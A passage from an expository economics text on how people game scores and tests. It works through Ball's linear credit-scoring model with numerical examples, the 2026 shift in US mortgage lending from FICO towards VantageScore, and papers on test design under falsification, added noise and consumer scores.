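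With the best score, feature 2 has a noise variance of 0.71 instead of 1, which makes it the better guide to creditworthiness. A lender that could see the features would want weights of 0.294 and 0.412, nearly the reverse of the proportions in the score. For example, a borrower whose features are 1 and 0, measured from their averages, gets a score of 0.40, and so does a borrower whose features are 0 and 1.42. If the lender could see their features, it would estimate the first borrower's creditworthiness at 0.29 and the second's at 0.59. The score is wrong about both, but 0.40 is the right average for all the borrowers who receive it, and the lender can't tell them apart.

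If the files leaked after borrowers had responded to the score, the lender would switch to 0.294 and 0.412, and its error would drop to 0.294. But if borrowers expected the leak, they would distort feature 2 as they do under full disclosure, and the error would return to 0.333.

### When a score has nothing to add

Let β = reg(θ | η) be the weights the receiver would use if nobody distorted anything. Ball's Theorem 2 shows that the best linear score gives a strictly lower error than full disclosure except when the full-disclosure weights are a multiple of β, which means that distortion has reduced the weight on every feature by the same factor. In the worked example, β is (0, 1), because undistorted utilisation would make credit history redundant. The full-disclosure weights are (1/3, 1/3), which are not a multiple of β, so the best score does better.

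Splitting the error into V and D helps explain this. Full-disclosure weights already minimise V + ½D, so a small move away from them leaves that sum almost unchanged. The total error, V + D, therefore changes by about half as much as D. The intermediary can reduce the error by adjusting the proportions to lower D while keeping the score obedient, unless distortion affects every feature symmetrically. With several features, almost any change in the variances would break that symmetry.

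### Which features get too much weight

A score *underweights* a feature if it gives that feature less weight than the receiver would choose after seeing all the features as distorted under that score, and *overweights* it if it gives more. In the worked example, the best score underweights utilisation, with a weight of 0.281 where the lender would choose 0.412, and overweights credit history, with 0.401 where the lender would choose 0.294.

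When errors are uncorrelated, a best score that differs from full disclosure underweights at least one feature and overweights at least one other (Theorem 3). The underweighting deters distortion. The overweighting is needed for obedience, because if the score gave every feature too little weight, its slope would be above 1 and the receiver would react to it more strongly than the intermediary intended.

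The theorem also ranks the features. The ratio of a feature's weight in the score to the weight the receiver would choose is higher for features with a higher value of

τ = σε³/σδ.

A feature with a low τ would be accurate if senders left it alone, but they differ widely in how well they can distort it. The score underweights such features the most.

The cube in τ comes from the ratio of distortion noise to a feature's own noise. With uncorrelated errors, the weights in β are proportional to 1/σε². Suppose the actual weights have the same proportions. The distortion noise in a feature, b²σδ², is then proportional to σδ²/σε⁴. Dividing by the feature's own noise variance, σε², gives a ratio proportional to σδ²/σε⁶, which is 1/τ². So when two features have the same τ, distortion makes up the same share of the noise in both and reduces both weights by the same factor.

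For instance, suppose one feature has σε = 1 and σδ = 1, and another has σε = 2 and σδ = 8. The second is worse in both respects, but both have τ = 1. Full disclosure gives them weights of 0.413 and 0.103, a ratio of four to one, just as an undistorted regression would. No linear score can do better than full disclosure here, even though the second feature is much more exposed to distortion.

Other things equal, the best score gives a more accurate feature a higher weight but also underweights it more, meaning that its weight falls further below the one the receiver would choose. This is because the receiver would rely heavily on an accurate feature, and that reliance leads senders to distort it.

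When the noise in different features is correlated, some weights can be negative, and under full disclosure the receiver's error can fall as distortion ability becomes more varied. Ball gives an example with two features and a trait of variance 9, in which the receiver puts a negative weight on the second feature to correct for noise in the first. Doubling the variance of distortion ability on the second feature lowers the receiver's error from 4.3167 to 4.3165, because both weights shrink slightly and the smaller weight on the first feature means less distortion there. This cannot happen with the best score. If ability becomes less varied, the intermediary can reduce the error by scaling up the weights in their old proportions until the score is obedient again.

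### A receiver that can commit

A receiver that can commit to its decision rule doesn't need an intermediary to hide anything, because it can see every feature and still use the weights it announced. Its problem is the scoring problem without the obedience constraint, so it minimises V + D over all weights. In the worked example, this gives weights of 0.364 and 0.272 and an error of 0.314.

If an intermediary issued a score with those weights, the effective weights would change, because the slope of the trait on the score would be 1.08 and the receiver would react accordingly. Once senders had adjusted, the effective weights would be 0.390 and 0.292, with an error of 0.319. This is very close to the best score, which puts slightly more relative weight on credit history.

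| | b₁ | b₂ | Distortion noise in feature 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Full disclosure (signalling) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.333 |
| Best score (scoring) | 0.401 | 0.281 | 0.71 | 0.318 |
| Committed receiver (screening) | 0.364 | 0.272 | 0.67 | 0.314 |

Theorem 4 shows that D, the variance that distortion adds to the decision, falls as commitment increases. D is highest if the receiver naively uses β, lower under signalling, lower again under scoring unless signalling and scoring coincide, and lowest under screening. In the example, D is 9, 0.111, 0.056 and 0.050, respectively.

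D is no higher under scoring than under signalling. The signalling weights minimise V + ½D, so V + ½D is no higher under signalling than under scoring. The scoring weights minimise V + D among obedient rules, which include the signalling weights, so V + D is no higher under scoring than under signalling. Adding the two inequalities gives the result. The comparison between scoring and screening is harder to prove because the screening weights are not obedient.

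If errors are uncorrelated, a committed receiver gives every feature a smaller weight than the best score does (Theorem 5). The receiver underweights at least one feature and need not overweight any. If two features are identical, for example, a committed receiver can underweight both, but a scorer can underweight one only by overweighting the other, so the best score is the same as full disclosure.

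Compared with signalling, screening can raise the weight on some features and lower it on others. Frankel and Kartik note that under certain conditions a committed receiver in Ball's model gives every feature less weight than under full disclosure, as in the one-feature case. The worked example doesn't meet those conditions. The committed lender gives credit history a weight of 0.364, compared with 0.333 under full disclosure, to make up for relying less on utilisation.

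### How large the gain is

The best score in the worked example lowers the error by less than 5 per cent compared with full disclosure, even though the two features differ in τ almost as much as they can. This reduction is still about four-fifths of what the lender could gain by committing to its own decisions.

Ball's running example has less extreme features. All the standard deviations are 1, except that distortion ability on feature 2 has a standard deviation of 2, so the values of τ are 1 and ½. Full disclosure gives weights of 0.338 and 0.285, and the best score changes them only slightly, to 0.350 and 0.273. The error is about 0.3770 under full disclosure (signalling), 0.3764 under scoring and 0.3747 under full commitment (screening). The score lowers the error by about 0.15 per cent, roughly a quarter of the reduction from full commitment.

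If nobody distorted, the error in this example would be 0.333. Distortion therefore raises the receiver's error by about 0.044 under full disclosure, and the best score removes just over 1 per cent of that increase. A score beats full disclosure only if the ratio of its weights is between about 1.19 and 1.38, so the intermediary would need good estimates of how noise and distortion ability vary. Theorem 2 guarantees a gain in almost every case, but the gain may be too small to matter in practice. Ball was similarly modest about credit scores in Blanding's 2026 profile for MIT, saying that "you can't completely eliminate the effects of this strategic behavior" but that different weights might do better.

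### Who pays for the distortion

None of the errors above include what senders spend on distortion. The average sender spends

½(b₁²μ₁ + … + bₖ²μₖ),

where μⱼ is the average distortion ability on feature j. Senders as a group get nothing for this money, because the average decision equals the average trait under all three arrangements. With uncorrelated errors, every weight is smaller under screening than under scoring, so screening costs the average sender less. If average ability on feature 2 is 10 in the worked example, the average sender spends 0.56 under full disclosure, 0.40 under the best score and 0.37 under screening.

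Senders can spend more on distortion under the best score than under full disclosure. In Ball's running example, the score shifts weight towards feature 1, so senders spend more on distorting that feature and less on the other. If average ability is the same on both features, total spending is about 1 per cent higher under the score than under full disclosure, so the receiver's small gain comes at the senders' expense. Screening lowers total spending by about 8 per cent.

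Senders who are bad at distorting lose the most. The receiver knows how much the average sender inflates each feature and allows for it in every decision, even for senders who inflated nothing. A sender with no distortion ability has no distortion cost, but the allowance lowers its decision by b₁²μ₁ + … + bₖ²μₖ, twice the average sender's distortion cost. In the worked example, this reduction is 1.11 under full disclosure and 0.79 under the best score. A sender with twice the average ability on every feature breaks even, because distortion raises its decision by as much as the allowance and its distortion cost combined.

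Ball notes that some senders with high distortion ability may prefer scoring to screening because decisions are more spread out under scoring. To prefer it, a sender must also have an above-average intrinsic level on at least one feature. An elliptical distribution is symmetric around its mean, so if no sender's ability is below zero, none can have more than twice the average ability, and high ability alone cannot make a sender better off under scoring.

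## What the scoring result depends on

In Ball's model, a single scorer that wants accurate decisions combines several features by a published linear rule, and the receiver sees only the score. The best score has a lower error than full disclosure in almost every case. Changing any of these conditions can shrink or remove the gain, or sometimes enlarge it. US mortgage lending never met all of the conditions, and in 2026 it moved further from meeting them.

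### One feature, and rules that are not linear

With only one feature, a linear score reveals it and so can't do better than full disclosure. But Ball notes that a non-linear rule could hide part of even a single feature. The simplest such rule is a pass mark.

Suppose one feature equals the trait when nobody distorts it. The trait has variance 1, and distortion ability averages 20 with a standard deviation of 3. If the combinations of trait and ability are spread evenly over an ellipse, no sender's trait is more than 2 from the average. At stakes of 3, the receiver's error is 0.596 in the linear equilibrium under full disclosure and 0.556 under the best linear rule it could commit to, as in the earlier one-feature table.

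If a certifier reports only whether the feature reaches a mark 7.7 above the average trait, nobody can pass without distorting. Passing raises the decision by about 1.47, so a sender of ability δ is willing to distort by up to √(2 × 1.47 × δ). About half the senders pass, and the receiver's error is about 0.46. Under a linear rule, distortion is proportional to ability, but here the most a sender will distort grows only with the square root of ability. Unequal ability therefore adds less to the receiver's error, if average ability is high compared with its spread.

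Non-linear behaviour can also help a receiver that sees the feature itself. Ball constructs an equilibrium in which every sender moves its feature to exactly one of two values, x_L or x_H. The receiver takes a higher decision at x_H than at x_L, and a very low one if it sees anything else. Let Δ be the gap between the two decisions. A sender chooses x_H if

Δ ≥ [(x_H − η)² − (x_L − η)²] / (2δ).

The η² terms cancel, and the condition becomes

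η + bδ ≥ (x_H + x_L)/2, where b = Δ/(x_H − x_L).

The choice depends on the intrinsic level and ability, but ability matters less the further apart x_L and x_H are. In the example, if x_L is 6.1 below the average trait and x_H is 10.1 above it, b is 0.1 and the receiver's error is 0.34, well below that of any linear rule. As x_L and x_H move further apart, the error falls towards 0.28.

Ball does not think such equilibria are realistic. They require the sender to control its feature perfectly and the receiver to measure it without error, and the sender must have no way of staying out. In the example, a sender whose feature is slightly off target has to expect a decision at least 2.4 below the average, although nobody's trait is more than 2 below it. No belief about the sender could justify that decision, so the receiver would have to be committed to it. (Ball describes a variant in which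 the trait can take any value and a suitable belief does justify it.)

The example still limits what Ball proves. If the senders and receiver settled on such an equilibrium, full disclosure would beat the best linear score. A scorer free to use any rule could also choose full disclosure, so it need never do worse than that, but the theorem that scoring does strictly better covers only linear rules. Ball keeps to linear rules for practical reasons, since the players need only run regressions and a lender can explain a decision by listing the weights.

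### When the receiver can see the file

The lender in the two-feature example of the previous section receives a score with weights of 0.401 on credit history and 0.281 on utilisation. If it learns the length of the borrower's credit history from another source, it can subtract credit history's contribution from the score and work out utilisation. It then knows both features, and the error returns to 0.333, its level under full disclosure. In general, a receiver who knows the score and all but one of the features can work out the last one.

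Each lender also has a reason to look at the file, even though lenders as a group would prefer that it stay closed. As with the leaked files in the previous section, a lender that sees the file does better while borrowers are still responding to the score, but the gain disappears once borrowers expect lenders to look.

In US mortgage lending, those who receive a borrower's credit score can also see the credit history behind it. Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect consumers' credit histories and distribute them in credit reports, according to the opinion in *In re FICO Antitrust Litigation Related Cases* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois). Most conventional lenders sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies regulated by the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), a loan must still come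 with reports from all three bureaus after the introduction of a second scoring model.

A published price list can partly substitute for withholding the credit report. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge upfront fees that vary with the borrower's score. A buyer that has fixed its fees in advance can't give utilisation more weight for one borrower, even if it has the report. This is closer to Ball's screening case, where the receiver commits to its decision, than to scoring. The commitment covers only the fees, so a lender deciding whether to make the loan can still use everything in the report.

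### Whether the scorer wants accuracy

Ball assumes that the intermediary wants accuracy because a monopolist such as FICO could keep a fixed share of the score's value to lenders, who needed it for mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That requirement weakens the argument as much as it supports it. A monopolist has to care about accuracy if lenders pay less, or buy fewer scores, when accuracy falls. Lenders that must buy the score whatever its quality can do neither. Bill Pulte, the director of FHFA, says that FICO has raised its price per score by 1,800 per cent since 2020, as Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*. Pulte is campaigning against the company, so his figure should be treated with some caution. But mortgage lenders have used the same model, Classic FICO, for decades, so better predictions are unlikely to explain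 a rise of anything like that size.

In October 2026, FICO said it would hold its wholesale mortgage price at $10 for lenders and brokers in one of its programmes. A flat price is compatible with Ball's interpretation if the seller sets it according to what the score is worth to lenders. But even a monopolist that received a fixed share of the reduction in the lender's error would have little reason to look for the best weights. That share is worth only 2.2 per cent more under the best score than under full disclosure in the two-feature example, and about 0.1 per cent more in Ball's own running example. A small commercial advantage from different weights would exceed that gain.

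### A second scorer

Ball assumes a single intermediary and leaves open whether competing ones could keep any of the gain. That assumption fit the market reasonably well when he wrote. The plaintiffs in the antitrust case quote a former chief financial officer of FICO as saying that the company had held over 90 per cent of the market for at least 13 years.

The rival is VantageScore, which the three bureaus created in 2006. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not accept it until 2026. They began a trial with up to 50 lenders on 1 May, and by the end of August lenders had used VantageScore 4.0 for more than 9 per cent of the mortgages the two companies had securitised since the trial began, as Once (2026) reports in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*. In September, FHFA opened it to every approved lender. Bolivar cites Fannie Mae data showing that 37 per cent of conventional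 applications in its underwriting system that month included a VantageScore. An application can carry both scores, so this figure isn't a market share. By early October, the three largest lenders all offered VantageScore, according to Finkelstein (2026), in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*.

FICO has its own newer model, FICO 10T, but FHFA says lenders cannot yet use it for loans they deliver to the two companies. Sinnock (2026) reports in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* that the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, is moving towards adopting FICO 10T in 2027.

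Ball's model gives some idea of what a second scorer might do. In the earlier example, two borrowers both score 0.40, one with features of 1 and 0 and the other with features of 0 and 1.42. A rival score that puts a weight of one third on each feature gives them 0.33 and 0.47. A lender that buys both scores can tell them apart and, because there are only two features, can reconstruct each borrower's whole file. Real files contain far more features than there are scores on the market, so two scores would reveal only part of a file.

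Competition can undo the gain even if every lender buys just one score. A rival could offer weights of 0.294 and 0.412, which best fit the files while borrowers are still responding to the incumbent's score. Its error would be 0.294, against the incumbent's 0.318, and lenders would switch. Borrowers would then manage their utilisation more, and the advantage would disappear. A small scorer has little influence on borrowers' behaviour, so it offers whatever weights fit the current data. If all scorers are small, the outcome is the same as under full disclosure, for the reason Frankel and Kartik give for competing banks.

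The same effect makes it harder to compare old and new models. FHFA says the new ones are more predictive of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published historical VantageScore 4.0 scores in July 2024 and FICO 10T scores in July 2026, both for loans going back to 2013. But lenders were using Classic FICO when those borrowers applied, so the borrowers had no comparable reason to manage their scores on the new models. Some of a new model's advantage on old loans could disappear once borrowers respond to it, and the size of that loss can't be measured from the historical data.

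Competition may also bring in new information, which Ball's model leaves out because its features are fixed. For instance, both newer models use rent payment history. Once reports that VantageScore 4.0 covers about 33 million more adults than either FICO model. For people who previously had no score, the gain from having one could easily be larger than the gain from better weights.

FHFA creates a further problem by letting lenders choose, loan by loan, which scoring model to use. A lender selling a mortgage to Fannie Mae wants the loan to look safe, so in that sale it has the sender's incentives. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that changes the fee. Lenders used to have to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before pricing, but since 1 October the same fee schedule has applied to both scores.

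Suppose the two scores have the same average, and the gap between them is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40 points. A lender that always submits the higher one raises the average submitted score by about 16 points. Fannie Mae could correct for this if every lender did it, but not if some check both scores and others check only one, because the submitted score would then depend partly on which lender the borrower used.

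Given this, some of the conduct alleged in the antitrust case looks different in terms of information. The plaintiffs allege that from 2015 FICO charged lenders seven times the usual rate if they bought its score to prequalify customers and also bought another score. They also allege that its contracts barred the bureaus from distributing a rival score that matched points to default risk in the same way. In November 2024, Judge Edmond Chang allowed the monopolisation claims against FICO to proceed but permanently dismissed those against the bureaus, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FICO Loses Bid to Nix Monopolization Claims in Credit Scores Case* (2024).

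Ball's gain would be a weak defence of a penalty for buying a second score. The penalty would help keep lenders from reconstructing the file, as the gain requires, but lenders already have the credit reports, and the gains in the worked examples are small compared with what a monopolist can charge.

### Random and secret rules

Making the rule less predictable to borrowers who game it doesn't help the scorer in the cases Ball considers. Rules that add noise to the score or draw the weights at random do no better than the best fixed linear rule, as long as the expected score is a linear function of the features.

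This is because senders in the model are risk-neutral, so their distortion depends only on the average weight. Suppose a lender that can commit to its rule plans to give utilisation a weight of 0.272, which gives an error of 0.314. If it instead chooses between weights of 0.172 and 0.372 by tossing a coin after borrowers have acted, the average weight is unchanged and borrowers distort exactly as before. But the coin toss adds 0.1² times the variance of utilisation (1.67) to the error, raising it to 0.331, almost as high as under full disclosure.

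Noise helps a scorer only by making a score obedient, and larger weights do that better. Starting from the committed lender's weights, the error would be 0.364 with added noise and 0.319 with larger weights. Random weights could still discourage distortion if senders were averse to risk. Ball cites Ederer and colleagues, who study this in a model of workers with several tasks.

Secrecy is different, because senders have to guess the weights. Ball points out that it could lower the error if it made everyone expect less from distortion, but raise it if people formed different beliefs. Let senders believe that a feature's weight is b on average, with variance v across senders, and let these beliefs be unrelated to ability. Distortion then has variance

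b²σδ² + v(μ² + σδ²),

where μ is average ability. Even if everyone had the same ability, the second term would remain.

In the two-feature example, if average ability on utilisation is 10, the best score produces distortion with a variance of 0.71 when its weight of 0.281 is public. The variance drops to 0.18 if secrecy leads every borrower to believe the weight is half as large, but rises to 1.80 if beliefs are right on average and have a standard deviation of 0.1. Average ability magnifies the effect of differences in borrowers' beliefs under a secret rule, but doesn't affect the receiver's error under a published one.

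Secrecy also weakens commitment. The scorer gives utilisation less weight than the data warrant to discourage distortion, and this works only if borrowers know about it. If they can't see the weights, the scorer gains by switching to those that fit the data best. Borrowers who foresee this will distort as much as they would under full disclosure.

In the Kenyan phone experiment, both rules were more accurate when participants couldn't see the formula. But participants had only a short time to work out a hidden formula, while borrowers have had decades to learn about credit scores. Borrowers also get "reason codes" with their scores, which list the reasons a score is not higher. Borrowers can learn from these what to change, but not the exact weights, so they can still hold different beliefs about the weights.

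### When the ability to distort is related to quality

Ball assumes that distortion ability is uncorrelated with the trait and with the intrinsic levels. He calls this stylised and assumes it to keep the model with several features tractable. His proof that the linear equilibrium is unique relies on this assumption. Frankel and Kartik found that several equilibria can exist with a single feature and a negative correlation.

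In practice, creditworthiness could be positively or negatively correlated with the ability to distort a credit file. Financially careful people may be both safer borrowers and better at managing their files, or people close to default may have put the most thought into looking safe. The two-feature example can represent both cases. In the table, creditworthiness can be correlated with the ability to distort utilisation, and everything else stays the same.

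| Correlation of ability with creditworthiness | Error under full disclosure | Error under best linear score | Weights in best score (history, utilisation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.417 | 0.383 | 0.468, 0.225 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.318 | 0.401, 0.281 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.211 | 0.269, 0.343 |

The score beats full disclosure in all three rows. Its advantage is largest, at about 8 per cent, when worse borrowers are better at distorting. Distortion then hides real differences in quality as well as adding noise, so discouraging it helps more. With a positive correlation between quality and the ability to distort, distortion is itself a sign of quality, and the scorer has less reason to discourage it. The gain in this example therefore does not require zero correlation, but the correlation affects the size of the gain and the weights that achieve it.

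### When the effort is productive

In all these calculations, the changes senders make to their features are pure waste. But a consumer who lowers their utilisation rate by paying off debt, rather than by opening another card, may become less likely to default. In that case, a scorer that gives utilisation less weight discourages useful repayment as well as distortion.

In a separate group of models, effort is productive and the aim is instead to find the rating that brings out the most of it. The answer also differs from the scoring result. Suppose that sellers' abilities lie between 0.9 and 1, that a seller of ability a can produce quality q at a cost of q²/(2a), and that buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If a certifier reveals quality exactly, each seller chooses q = a. If the certifier reports only whether quality reaches 1.8, every seller is willing to produce exactly 1.8,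 because buyers assume that a product without the certificate is worthless. Quality almost doubles, and sellers' profits, which were between 0.45 and 0.5, fall to between 0 and 0.18.

Buyers know the quality exactly in both cases, so the two ratings have the same mean squared error. The pass mark is better only for someone who wants higher quality, such as a regulator concerned with product safety.

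A high pass mark works in this example because sellers' abilities are so similar. When abilities differ more, one discourages less able sellers from trying. Xiao (2024), in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*, shows that among ratings that involve no randomness, a pass/fail test gives the highest average quality if abilities are concentrated towards the top of the range. If they cluster around a middle value, it is better to set a minimum standard and publish exact scores above it. Zapechelnyuk had earlier found conditions under which each form best encourages sellers to invest in quality, but Xiao notes that those for pass/fail require the differences in ability to be small.

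In other models, the market wants to know about ability that effort doesn't change. Hörner and Lambert (2021) study one such model, by Bengt Holmström, in which people work hard so that employers will think them able. According to Ball, Hörner and Lambert find the form of feedback that maximises effort. A rating designed to do this has to keep the reward for looking good high, whereas Ball's scorer tries to lower that reward wherever people differ in how well they can fake.

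*Inputs or Outputs* (Camboni and Carnehl, 2025) lets the certifier choose what to test as well as how to report it. Energy Star certifies an output, the energy an appliance uses, while organic labels certify an input, the way farmers grow food. Buyers care only about output, but the paper shows that testing output alone is never the best way to raise it. If output is productivity times input, a firm that is twice as productive can reach the same mark with half the input, so the firms whose input would add most to output can pass with the least. A test of input makes both firms use the same amount of input.

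Testing inputs also has a weakness, because it doesn't guarantee anything about output. If buyers think little of the certificate, they pay little for it, so firms don't invest and the low opinion turns out to be right. A certifier should test only inputs if it can count on buyers' confidence, and otherwise test both inputs and output. In the best pass/fail test that combines them, a firm passes if its output clears a high bar, or if its output clears a lower bar and the firm has also invested a required amount.

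## Noise, falsified tests and scores that remember the past

Ball's score improves on full disclosure by combining several features so that the receiver cannot see them separately. A designer who can measure only one feature can still gain, depending on the setting, by adding noise to the signal, designing a test that accounts for cheating, or changing how quickly old data lose weight in a score.

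### Adding noise to a single signal

Noise destroys information directly, so it helps only if senders respond by distorting less. Ball cites Rick (2013) and Whitmeyer (2024) as studies of this trade-off in signalling games with one signal. In Spence's market, noise cannot help, because education already reveals each worker's productivity.

Noise can help when senders would otherwise all look alike. Suppose half the sellers on a platform have quality 1 and half have quality 0. Good sellers have clean records, while bad sellers have complaints that they can remove at a cost of 0.36. A seller's payoff is the buyers' estimate of its quality, minus any removal cost. If buyers see the records, every bad seller removes its complaints, because a clean record is worth at least 0.5 even when everyone has one. Buyers learn nothing, and their mean squared error is 0.25.

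Suppose the platform instead hides the records and publishes a report on each seller that is right 80 per cent of the time. If bad sellers leave their records alone, buyers put quality at 0.8 after a good report and 0.2 after a bad one. Removing complaints would raise a bad seller's chance of a good report from 0.2 to 0.8. Multiplied by the 0.6 gap between the buyers' two estimates, that increase is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Removing the complaints costs the same amount, so bad sellers have no reason to do it. The buyers' error falls to 0.16. Average payoffs also rise, from 0.50 to 0.68 for good sellers and from 0.14 to 0.32 for bad ones.

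More generally, if the report is wrong with probability ε, faking is worth (1 − 2ε)². The best ε makes this equal to the cost of faking, c, and leaves an error of (1 − c)/4. Without noise, the error is 1/4 when c is below a half, and (1 − c)/2 when c is between a half and 1, because then only some bad sellers fake. If c is above 1, nobody fakes even without noise, so adding noise only increases the error.

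Adding noise also hurts the receiver in the linear one-feature model. With all variances 1, adding noise of variance 0.5 to the feature lowers the equilibrium weight from 0.68 to 0.55. Senders then distort less, so the variance due to distortion falls from 0.47 to 0.31, but the total noise variance rises to 0.81 and the receiver's error rises from 0.318 to 0.446. No amount of added noise could help here, because if the report became more accurate overall, the receiver would give it more weight and senders would distort more than before.

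The platform avoids this because its random errors weaken both the seller's influence over the report and the buyers' reaction to it. In the linear model, an extra unit of distortion still raises the noisy report by one unit, so noise discourages distortion only by making the report less useful. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg (2019), who argue for random allocations in a problem where the receiver has only two choices.

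The platform also has to keep its promise, because once bad sellers have stopped removing complaints, buyers would rather see the records.

### Tests that allow for cheating

The platform's errors affect good and bad sellers alike. A designer that knows what cheating costs can better choose which sellers the errors affect. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a sender that can secretly change what goes into a test. One example is a carmaker that fits a "defeat device", software that lowers a vehicle's emissions only during tests.

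The sender has a state s, which is the receiver's gain from approving the sender. In the emissions case, s is the legal limit minus the car's true emissions. The receiver wants to approve states of zero or more and reject the rest, while every sender values approval at 1. Falsifying state s as state t costs γc(t|s), which rises with the distance between s and t, and γ scales the cost of all falsification. The certifier publishes a test that sets the probability of an "approve" recommendation for each submitted state.

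In their illustrations, Perez-Richet and Skreta spread states evenly between −3 and 2 and assume that a falsification of size d costs γd/(1 + d). The average state is −0.5, so without a test the receiver rejects every sender. With perfect information it would gain 0.4 per sender.

A pass mark at zero would be a perfect test if nobody cheated. At γ = 2, however, senders between −1 and 0 falsify their state as 0. The receiver approves them along with the qualified senders and gains only 0.3. At γ = 1.5 or below, so many unqualified senders are willing to falsify that a pass is worth nothing to the receiver.

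Raising the mark to 1 solves the problem at γ = 2. A sender at 0 would incur a cost of 2 × ½ = 1 to reach it, the full value of approval, so no sender below zero tries. Senders between 0 and 1 falsify, and all of them pass, so the receiver approves exactly the senders it wants to approve. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*, because falsification by qualified senders corrects for a standard that is deliberately too strict. The cost of falsification averages 0.12 per sender under both marks, but under the higher mark the qualified senders bear it.

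When falsifying reduces a sender's payoff less, some unqualified senders would gain by falsifying even up to the highest mark, 2. At γ = 1.3, doing so would reduce the payoff of a sender just below zero by 0.87, while approval is worth 1. The best test therefore gives that sender a 13 per cent chance of approval if it submits its true state, so that it gains nothing by falsifying. The chance is smaller for worse senders, falling to about 7 per cent at −0.5 and zero below −1.33. Qualified senders all falsify up to 2 and are approved. Only about 1.6 per cent of all senders are unqualified and approved.

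At γ = 1, this would require sometimes approving even senders below −2, which would hurt the receiver more than it helped. The certifier instead approves only 80 per cent of those who reach the mark.

| Cost of falsifying, γ | Best mark | Chance of approval at the mark | Receiver's gain, pass mark at 0 | Receiver's gain, best test | Sender's average payoff, best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.306 | 0.162 |
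| 1.3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.393 | 0.181 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.277 |

Theorem 1 shows that a test of this form is the best of all possible tests, not just the best pass mark. Its main assumption is that falsifying in one jump never costs more than making the same change in two steps. The quadratic cost in Ball's model violates this assumption, since two changes of size 1 cost 2 units and one change of size 2 costs 4. Perez-Richet and Skreta also prove that every optimal test involves productive falsification, so a certifier that insisted on honest submissions would do worse.

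At γ = 1.5 the receiver decides as accurately as if it could see everything, but qualified senders spend about two-thirds of the value of their approvals on falsifying. A regulator that cared about carmakers' costs might accept some mistakes to reduce that spending.

Unlike Ball's receiver, this one gains nothing from committing to its decision. A recommendation fails only if the receiver would do better by ignoring it. The certifier can always offer an uninformative test, and the best test must do at least as well as that, so the receiver is willing to follow its recommendation.

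#### When the receiver can detect falsification

Suppose the receiver learns how often the sender falsifies, but not in which cases. A receiver that could commit would threaten to reject everything after any falsification, and so make perfect decisions. If the receiver can't commit, the certifier can design reports that lose their value when the sender falsifies.

In one example, a third of products are worth +1 to the receiver and the rest −1, and passing a bad product off as good costs nothing. If falsification were undetectable, no test could inform the receiver. If it is detectable, the certifier can use three reports. A good product receives "high" two-thirds of the time and "middle" otherwise. A bad one receives "middle" one time in six and "low" otherwise. Without falsification, "middle" products are worth zero on average, so the receiver is just willing to approve them. Any falsification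 adds bad products to that group, and the receiver rejects all of it. The sender would lose as much from that rejection as it could gain by falsifying, so it stays honest. The receiver gains 0.222 per product, two-thirds of what full information would give.

Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that with two states the best test has a continuum of passing grades. This test provides at least half the value of full information, even when cheating is free.

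#### When a score is enough

Senders may also hold soft information, such as their tastes, that they can misreport freely. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024), a paper marked preliminary, examines when a designer should use this information. In a general mechanism, the sender first reports its characteristics, the designer then requests a score, and the decision may depend on both the report and the score. Under a score-based rule, the decision depends only on the score.

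For a yes-or-no decision, the score alone suffices if the mechanism would request one score from each type of sender rather than choosing at random. Two senders who submit the same score could each claim to be the other, so truthful reporting requires them to have the same chance of approval.

Their college example has four equally common kinds of applicant, with high or low scores and with or without an interest in football. The college wants everyone except low scorers with no interest in football. Falsifying a score costs as much as admission is worth. The college can simply admit everyone who reports a high score. Low scorers interested in football then falsify their scores and get in, while other low scorers, who would gain nothing by falsifying, stay honest.

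This arrangement leaves the football players with no net benefit from admission. If the college minds that enough, it can ask applicants whether they play football. It admits low scorers who say they play, but requires a falsified high score from them only three times in four. To stop low scorers who don't play from lying, it must admit a quarter of them. The college now needs to commit to its decisions, because it would prefer to reject these non-players once it knew who they were.

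Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when senders differ only in their natural score and the receiver cares only about the decision, a test is enough under both linear and quadratic falsification costs, without the receiver committing or the sender reporting anything else. With quadratic costs, the cost of a small change is close to zero, and the best rule can have some unqualified senders falsify as well. For example, if states are spread evenly from −2 to 1 and falsification costs are low, a sender at −0.5 submits 0.25.

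These tests all take place once. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer that keeps a worker on probation and chooses a new test at every moment, but cannot commit to later ones. A bad worker can imitate a good one at a cost, which limits how much the employer can learn at a time. Unless the employer's beliefs stay constant when no news arrives, each test can produce either passes, which lead to hiring, or failures, which lead to firing, but not both. An employer that could commit would keep the same test throughout probation.

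### Scores with a long memory

Repeated dealings also matter in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Bonatti and Cisternas, 2019), where a buyer meets one firm after another. Each firm sees a score based on the buyer's past purchases, uses it to estimate what the buyer is willing to pay, and sets a price. The buyer is the sender here but wants to look worse, that is, less willing to pay.

Let θ be the buyer's willingness to pay for the first unit. In a single encounter, the buyer buys θ − p units at price p, and a firm that estimates θ at M charges M/2. When later firms will see a record of the purchase, the buyer buys less to keep future prices down. Buyers with a high θ cut back more, because they buy more units and so gain more from a lower price. Purchases therefore vary less with θ and reveal less about it.

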